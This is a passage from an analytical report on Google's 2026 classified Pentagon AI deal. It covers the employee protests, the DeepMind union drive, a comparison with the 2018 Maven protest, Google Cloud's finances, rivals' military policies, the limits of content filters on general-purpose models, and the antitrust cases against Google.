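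Senior researchers also had other reasons to leave that summer. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* lists delayed models and pressure from competitors alongside the protests, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites exhaustion at DeepMind. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news about Dean and Hassabis, who gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive the same day. Pichai had tried in several meetings to keep Dean's group, according to an article that Turner quotes. Turner was probably right that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, but it is unclear whether it would have given up the Pentagon deal to do so.

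### The union drive

In May, about a week after the signing, DeepMind staff in Britain began seeking union recognition. They wanted Google to commit not to pursue weapons or contracts that harm or surveil people. They also wanted the right to refuse projects that violate their personal ethics, and negotiations over uses of AI that affect their jobs. The Verge Today (2026) reported that staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini.

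A research strike would imitate the most effective protest of 2018, when nine engineers refused to build an air gap feature. By 2026 Google already had air-gapped products and a finished model, so there was no single component that a few people could refuse to build. Researchers can still withhold improvements to the next model, but many more of them would have to take part before the Pentagon noticed. DeepMind staff do not appear to have held a research strike so far.

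After talks about voluntary recognition failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said that management had "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to human resources staff. Tom Hewett, a Google DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

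By 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, writes that the union would negotiate for 1,200 people in London, while WIRED put the number at roughly 1,000 in product-focused roles. The organisers hope more than half of the staff will vote. If the union wins, Google will have to negotiate with it but won't have to give staff a right to refuse military projects. A union in London also couldn't bind Google's American staff, who could do the same work.

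*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google also agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a change in the law on access to workplaces. That agreement is separate from the DeepMind application.

### The protests of 2018 and 2026 compared

| | Maven, 2018 | Classified amendment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the main letter | About 3,100 in April, more than 4,600 by June | About 600 on delivery, perhaps 1,000 a week later |
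| Alphabet's workforce | About 85,000 | About 190,000 |
| Signers as a share of the workforce | About 5 percent | 0.3 to 0.5 percent |
| Resignations | About a dozen by mid-May | Mayrhofer, Turner, Liguori and an unknown number of others |
| Time for protest | Three months from the news to Google's decision | The deal was signed on the day of the letter |
| Outcome | Google did not seek a new contract | Google signed and has kept the deal |

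The workforce figures come from Alphabet's reports for March 2018 and late 2025. The share of the workforce that signed the 2018 letter was at least ten times the share that signed the 2026 letter. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the decline, because the 2018 letter collected signatures for two months and the 2026 letter came mostly from people who work on AI. The share of DeepMind staff who signed in 2026 was surely higher than half a percent, though there is no public breakdown by unit. Even so, the number of signers fell sharply while the company more than doubled in size.

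Laura Nolan, a former employee, blames layoffs and closed forums for making protest harder. An anonymous DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune also points to automation, which is shrinking the number of jobs in the industry. These pressures probably affect ordinary engineers more than leading AI researchers, who can easily find work elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's safety team approached Turner after he left, and he declined.

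Internal restrictions made organising slower but did not prevent it. Turner found 250 signers in about two days by writing to people individually. Liguori's deleted links suggest that moderators limited what staff could discuss, at least about Gaza. The dismissals of 2024 may have discouraged some people from trying anything stronger than a petition.

Secrecy probably mattered more. The researcher said some staff had not heard of the letter because there was no internal communication about the matter. In 2018, employees learned of Maven while the contract was running, about a year before it expired. In 2026, they knew of the negotiation only from press reports, and Google signed the deal before answering employees.

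Google can also point out that its rivals have signed, but it could have made a similar argument in 2018, when Microsoft and Amazon were selling to the Pentagon. Fortune (2018) described a second petition that asked Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM to stay out of "the business of war". The government's punishment of Anthropic was newer, and it gave executives a reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

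Support from outside the company was also weaker than during the Maven protest, which more than 700 academics eventually backed. In February 2026, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, to help rally the field. Russell told a conference in Paris that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI would probably poll its members on a statement supporting Anthropic. Turner writes that the association never held the poll, and that its interim director gave him a series of reasons, including that it needed more time to draft a statement.

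It may also be too early to compare the two outcomes fully. The 2018 protest stopped Google from seeking another contract but did not end the existing one. The 2025 contract appears to run until July 2027, when Google will have to decide whether to continue.

### Pentagon doubts about Google

On 18 March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said that employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic had added to these worries. Some people in the administration feared that Google might accept broad terms and then "bow out again".

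Turner, who quotes the article, takes some credit for the hesitation because he had recruited Dean and nearly half of the other Google signers of the brief. The article partly supports him, but it also cites the 2018 protest as a cause. Officials overcame their doubts within six weeks, so at most the staff delayed the deal.

The employees' protest may have made the terms stricter for Google, because a buyer that fears a supplier will change its mind has good reason to deny it a veto and require it to help adjust the safety filters. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon asked for those terms because of the protests, and it wanted broad rights from every vendor anyway. But the doubts about Google as a supplier show that employees can affect a company's reputation long after management has stopped listening to them.

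### The staff who have not spoken

Almost everything the public knows about opinion inside Google comes from people who oppose the deal. They chose to speak, and some were already campaigning on other issues. Their accounts are good evidence of what they did and why they left, but not of what most employees think. More than 99 percent of the workforce did not sign the letter to Pichai. Some of them support military work, some do not care, and some never heard of the letter.

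Employees who favour the work have had little reason to speak, because the company is already doing what they want. In 2018, supporters of Maven argued their case at sessions that Diane Greene hosted. In 2026, executives and spokespeople have publicly defended the classified amendment, but no employee outside management appears to have done so under their own name. The staff who Hewett says oppose the union do not necessarily support the Pentagon deal, since people can dislike unions for many reasons.

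Other critics have kept quiet. Breese reports that Google employees sign a lifetime agreement not to disparage the company, and Liguori feared that Google would sue her. In early November, after she had spoken out, an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the agreement against people who criticise the company after leaving, so more accounts may follow, at least from Britain.

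A union ballot at DeepMind would measure staff opinion better than any petition so far, because it would include people who never sign letters. But staff would be voting on whether they want a union, and some will vote yes because they worry about their jobs.

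## Money, rivals and a changed industry

Google Cloud was losing money when Google gave up Maven, with an operating loss of $4.3 billion in 2018 (Alphabet, 2021). It earned $13.9 billion in 2025 (Alphabet, 2026) and $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). The division sells office software as well as computing and AI, so much of this growth is unrelated to products the military might buy.

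| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's revenue | $136.8 billion | $402.8 billion |
| Google Cloud's revenue | $5.8 billion | $58.7 billion |
| Google Cloud's operating result | Loss of $4.3 billion | Profit of $13.9 billion |
| Pentagon contract, average per year | About $10 million (Google's share of Maven) | At most $100 million (2025 contract) |
| Contract as a share of cloud revenue | 0.17 percent | At most 0.17 percent |

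Even if the Pentagon spends up to the $200 million ceiling, the 2025 contract is no larger relative to Google Cloud's size than Maven was. The contract figures spread that ceiling over the two years the contract appears to run, and Google's expected $15 million from Maven over 18 months. The Pentagon committed $2 million when the 2025 contract was signed, and Google Cloud now takes in that much revenue in less than nine minutes.

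Money from the contract itself therefore cannot explain the decision. It would have been a stronger motive in 2018. The $250 million a year that Google's sales staff may have hoped for from Maven equaled 4 percent of Google Cloud's revenue at the time. The JEDI cloud contract would have averaged $1 billion a year, or 17 percent of that revenue, for a division that badly needed customers. Google gave up Maven and did not bid for JEDI, which it might well have lost anyway.

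### Access to larger federal contracts

Leaked emails from 2018 show that Google's sales staff valued Maven, a small contract, for what it could lead to. No comparable document about the 2025 contract or the classified amendment has become public, but it is reasonable to infer the same motive because Google sells Gemini to the government so cheaply.

The Pentagon's budget reached $1 trillion in fiscal year 2026. Toh and Ayoub calculate from spending forecasts that AI-related programs for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Much of that will pay for aircraft, headsets and missile defences that Google does not make. Google does sell cloud computing for defence and intelligence agencies, a market reportedly worth tens of billions more.

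Even if Google eventually won $2 billion a year of this work, ten times the ceiling of the 2025 contract, that would be less than 2 percent of Google Cloud's revenue at its current rate. It would matter a great deal to the people who run Google Public Sector, but much less to Alphabet.

Selling to the Pentagon has also become easier for Google. In 2018 it still had to build an air gap feature and earn security ratings that its rivals already held. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reports that Microsoft needed years of investment in specialised infrastructure before defence agencies could use OpenAI's models on its cloud. Google had made similar investments by 2025, so further contracts probably cost it less to take on. This lower cost may explain Google's reversal better than the size of the contracts does, but nobody at Google has said so publicly.

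Another financial reason, Hays suggests, is that AI companies are under pressure to show a return on enormous investments, and the Pentagon pays its suppliers well for many years. This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing money, better than it fits Google. In 2025 Alphabet's operations generated about $73 billion more cash than it spent on capital projects. Its cash flow has since turned negative, reaching minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent a record $51.4 billion on capital projects, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). At that rate, the full $200 million would cover less than nine hours of capital spending.

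Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* calls defence AI "immaterial" to Alphabet's revenue and notes that Google has the cash to take bigger losses than either rival. It also quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thinks Google needs to rely less on consumer advertising. Defence work could help with that only slightly. This suggests Google could have afforded to lose the classified contract more easily than Anthropic could, unless the government had also punished Google as it did Anthropic.

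### Maven without Google

Microsoft and Amazon soon took over work that Google left, according to contracts found by Jack Poulson and described in Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. The most valuable part went to Palantir. At first, soldiers viewed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, began working with Palantir, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and others on a single platform for the video, the data and the detections. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System, according to Kraus's review in Lawfare.

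Google had worked mainly on recognising objects, while Palantir's new platform combined and displayed the results, so Palantir did not simply take over Google's job. But Palantir apparently worked on recognition too. The Next Web (2019) relayed a Business Insider report that the company was building AI to analyse drone video, in a project its staff called "Tron" after the 1982 film.

Maven cost about $70 million in its first year. The ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. Toh and Ayoub write that Maven now draws on phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors as well as video. Every combatant command, the headquarters that direct US operations around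 the world, uses the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, decided to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a long-term program with dedicated funding. In a memo that DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he wrote that this would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop the system. Aaj TV's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026) reported that the change would take effect by the end of September. Feinberg moved responsibility for Maven to the Pentagon's AI office, according to heise online's *Palantir*. That office also manages the 2025 contract with Google.

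The protesters' open letter of 2018 asked Google to stay out of the business of war, and for several years Google did keep its AI out of projects comparable to Maven. The protest did not stop the military from using AI to find targets, but the letter had not asked for that. Another company built a billion-dollar business on the project Google had left. Google's managers may have drawn a commercial lesson from this, though that is conjecture.

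Google was fairly easy to replace on Maven, so the episode does not prove that one company's refusal never matters. Google gave away its machine-learning tools, and many companies could train a network to recognise a truck. In 2026 only a few American companies could supply a leading general model, so each refusal removed more of the supply. Even so, OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline. The Pentagon would have had a harder time if several suppliers had held out together, as Turner urged the industry to do that week. The Pentagon may also have learned from Maven that depending on one supplier is risky, though it has not applied the lesson to Palantir. Poulson reports in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* that officials certified the company as the sole source of the Maven Smart System.

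### How rivals opened their models to the military

Google dropped its pledge on weapons after three competitors relaxed their policies. The Intercept reported that OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms of service in January 2024. Sam Altman had once said there were things he would "never do with the Department of Defense", according to Hays. Meta had prohibited military use of its Llama models, and Anthropic had designed Claude to be "harmless". Both companies opened their models to defence work in November 2024. Google rewrote its AI Principles three months later.

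Microsoft and Amazon had kept selling to the military throughout. Toh and Ayoub describe an Army contract worth up to $22 billion for Microsoft to make augmented-reality headsets, which the Army reassigned to the weapons maker Anduril after Microsoft failed to produce an effective prototype. Hays calls Amazon's cloud business perhaps the Pentagon's largest cloud provider. Microsoft and Amazon were also the main backers of the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively. By the end of 2024, both of Google's big cloud competitors had a close partner that had a leading model and did not generally ban military work.

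Google had its own cloud and its own model, but it had also publicly promised not to deploy AI for weapons. A Pentagon buyer could reasonably wonder whether that promise would get in the way later. This gave Google a commercial reason to delete the promise, regardless of the size of any one contract. The sequence of policy changes is public, but we can only infer that this reason influenced Google, because in 2025 the company cited competition between countries for leadership in AI, not competition with Microsoft or Amazon.

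Palantir and Anduril also made the market look attractive. Both have increased their defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors, according to Toh and Ayoub. In 2025 Palantir won an Army contract worth up to $10 billion. One venture capitalist told Hays that executives' attitudes began to shift after the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published "American Dynamism", an essay presenting defence technology as patriotic work, about two years earlier. The investor said the essay helped persuade executives that serving the military was good. A former Pentagon official told her that some contractors try to stay out of the "kill chain", but that their concerns can fade once large sums become available. Both sources were describing the industry in general, and neither claimed to know why Google acted.

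A company could open its model to defence work without accepting every lawful use. Anthropic served the military for more than a year while keeping its ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend questions how much such red lines mean, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to help develop "autonomous systems" for the Pentagon. Those systems need not be weapons, but what the limits prohibit depends heavily on definitions missing from the public contracts. Rivals' behaviour made it easier for Google to drop its ban in 2025, but Google remained free to keep specific limits.

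### From one task to any task

Changes in the technology have also made military uses harder to refuse. Maven's first software could recognise only the kinds of object that people had labelled for it. To transcribe radio calls, engineers would have had to gather recordings and train a different model. Google's staff could see what they were building, and the company could stop helping by leaving the project.

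Gemini is a foundation model, meaning that Google trains it on huge amounts of text, images and other data, and each user then sets the task in ordinary words. One Pentagon employee might give it 40 maintenance reports and ask which trucks are most likely to break down, while another might give it 40 surveillance reports and ask which buildings are most likely to shelter fighters. In both cases the model reads documents, picks out the relevant facts and ranks the results. Google does not have to write new code or train another model for the second request.

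The July 2025 contracts suit this kind of product. The Intercept found that each company's single agreement covers prototypes for logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Those prototypes later became the basis of the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. A company willing to help with logistics but not targeting could not separate the two by turning down a single project. It would have to write the limit into the contract, build it into the model or its filters, or refuse the customer altogether.

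Filters are of limited help here. They work best when a forbidden request looks different from a permitted one, as a request for a nerve agent recipe usually does. The questions about trucks and buildings have the same form. A filter that blocked every request to rank buildings in surveillance reports would also stop an analyst from looking for hostages. One based on the user's purpose would need information the prompt may not contain.

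Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest, but its licence may still permit the Pentagon to use Gemini for the same kind of work. Another successful proposal, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use OpenAI's model to turn voice commands into instructions for machines, according to Toh and Ayoub. This is an ordinary language task that any leading model can do. The Pentagon could presumably use Gemini for it under the classified amendment if the use was lawful and the model ran in a data centre and not on the drone.

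A company can still make some choices project by project. A working military system needs data feeds, an interface and software that passes the model's answers to other equipment, and often engineers to adapt them. Google can refuse to do this work, as it did in the contest, and that could slow a program down. But once the Pentagon has the model, it can do much of the work itself or hire another contractor.

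The move to general models therefore explains why Google's 2018 rule about a technology's "principal purpose" became hard to apply. It doesn't explain why Google deleted the rule instead of rewriting it to cover uses, or why the company accepted a licence for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sold the same kind of general model, but its terms excluded two uses.

### Ukraine, China and the second Trump administration

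Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to what Toh and Ayoub call the world's first large-scale drone war. They say it partly inspired the Pentagon's investment in autonomous systems. The war's influence on the Pentagon is therefore fairly well documented, but its influence on Google is less clear. Demis Hassabis cited geopolitical uncertainty when he defended the new AI Principles, but that could refer to many things. The war also gave reasons for caution, because autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made errors, were difficult to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming.

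Google's leaders named competition over AI as a reason for its reversal in 2025, and people who favour military AI usually mean competition with China. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has warned that "the West has empirically lost deterrence" against China, which he blames on regulation and bureaucracy. His company profits when the Pentagon buys technology faster. The argument was already familiar in 2018, when Robert Work used it against Google's withdrawal without persuading the company, so at most Google later gave it more weight.

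The second Trump administration took office two weeks before Google deleted the pledge. It has since expanded the Pentagon's budget by more than 13 percent, and in January 2026 Hegseth demanded in writing that contracts allow any lawful use. That demand clearly influenced the terms Google accepted that April. But the industry's move toward the military began earlier. Google won a place on the Pentagon's shared cloud contract in 2022, OpenAI changed its policy a year before Trump returned to office, and Meta and Anthropic changed theirs while Joe Biden was still president. Three weeks after the 2024 election, Hays wrote that defence work might "suit the political moment well", but she was describing relationships that companies had been building for months.

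### The antitrust cases

The administration also had power over Google outside defence, because the Justice Department was suing the company over its main business. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled against Google in a search case. The final judgment restricts how Google distributes its services and makes it share some search data with competitors. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department in February, according to Alphabet's July quarterly report (2026). In April 2025 another judge found that Google had unfairly excluded rivals from part of the market for advertising technology, the software that places ads on websites. The Justice Department wanted her to order a break-up.

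Both cases were open when Google signed the classified amendment, and far more money depended on them than on the Pentagon. Google's advertising brought in $294.7 billion in 2025, so one percent of it was worth nearly 15 times the ceiling of the 2025 contract. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11 percent in late trading on 28 October 2026, a loss of over $280 billion in market value, after search revenue grew by 12 percent instead of the 15 percent analysts expected. Gerut reports that heavy spending also worried investors.

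Google therefore had a strong reason to avoid offending the administration, and Turner cited the antitrust cases when he predicted internally that the company would give in. But there is no public evidence that officials offered Google leniency, threatened it with harsher treatment or linked the antitrust cases to its military work in discussions. The Justice Department appealed the search judgment seven months after Google won the 2025 contract, and it does not appear to have withdrawn its request for a break-up after the classified amendment.

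Google won a favourable ruling in September 2026, when Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up its advertising technology business and ordered changes in its conduct instead, as Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz* reports. The ruling is poor evidence of a political favour, because the judge rejected what the administration's own lawyers had asked for. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) blames the judges in both cases for remedies he considers too weak. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in court, so he had little reason to excuse the Justice Department if he thought it had gone easy on Google.

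The Justice Department and Google have since jointly asked the appeals court to give the search case priority and hear arguments as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Opponents often agree on a timetable, so it would be more suspicious if the department dropped its appeal or settled on terms that its own lawyers had called inadequate. Even that would not prove that Google had won leniency in exchange for Gemini.
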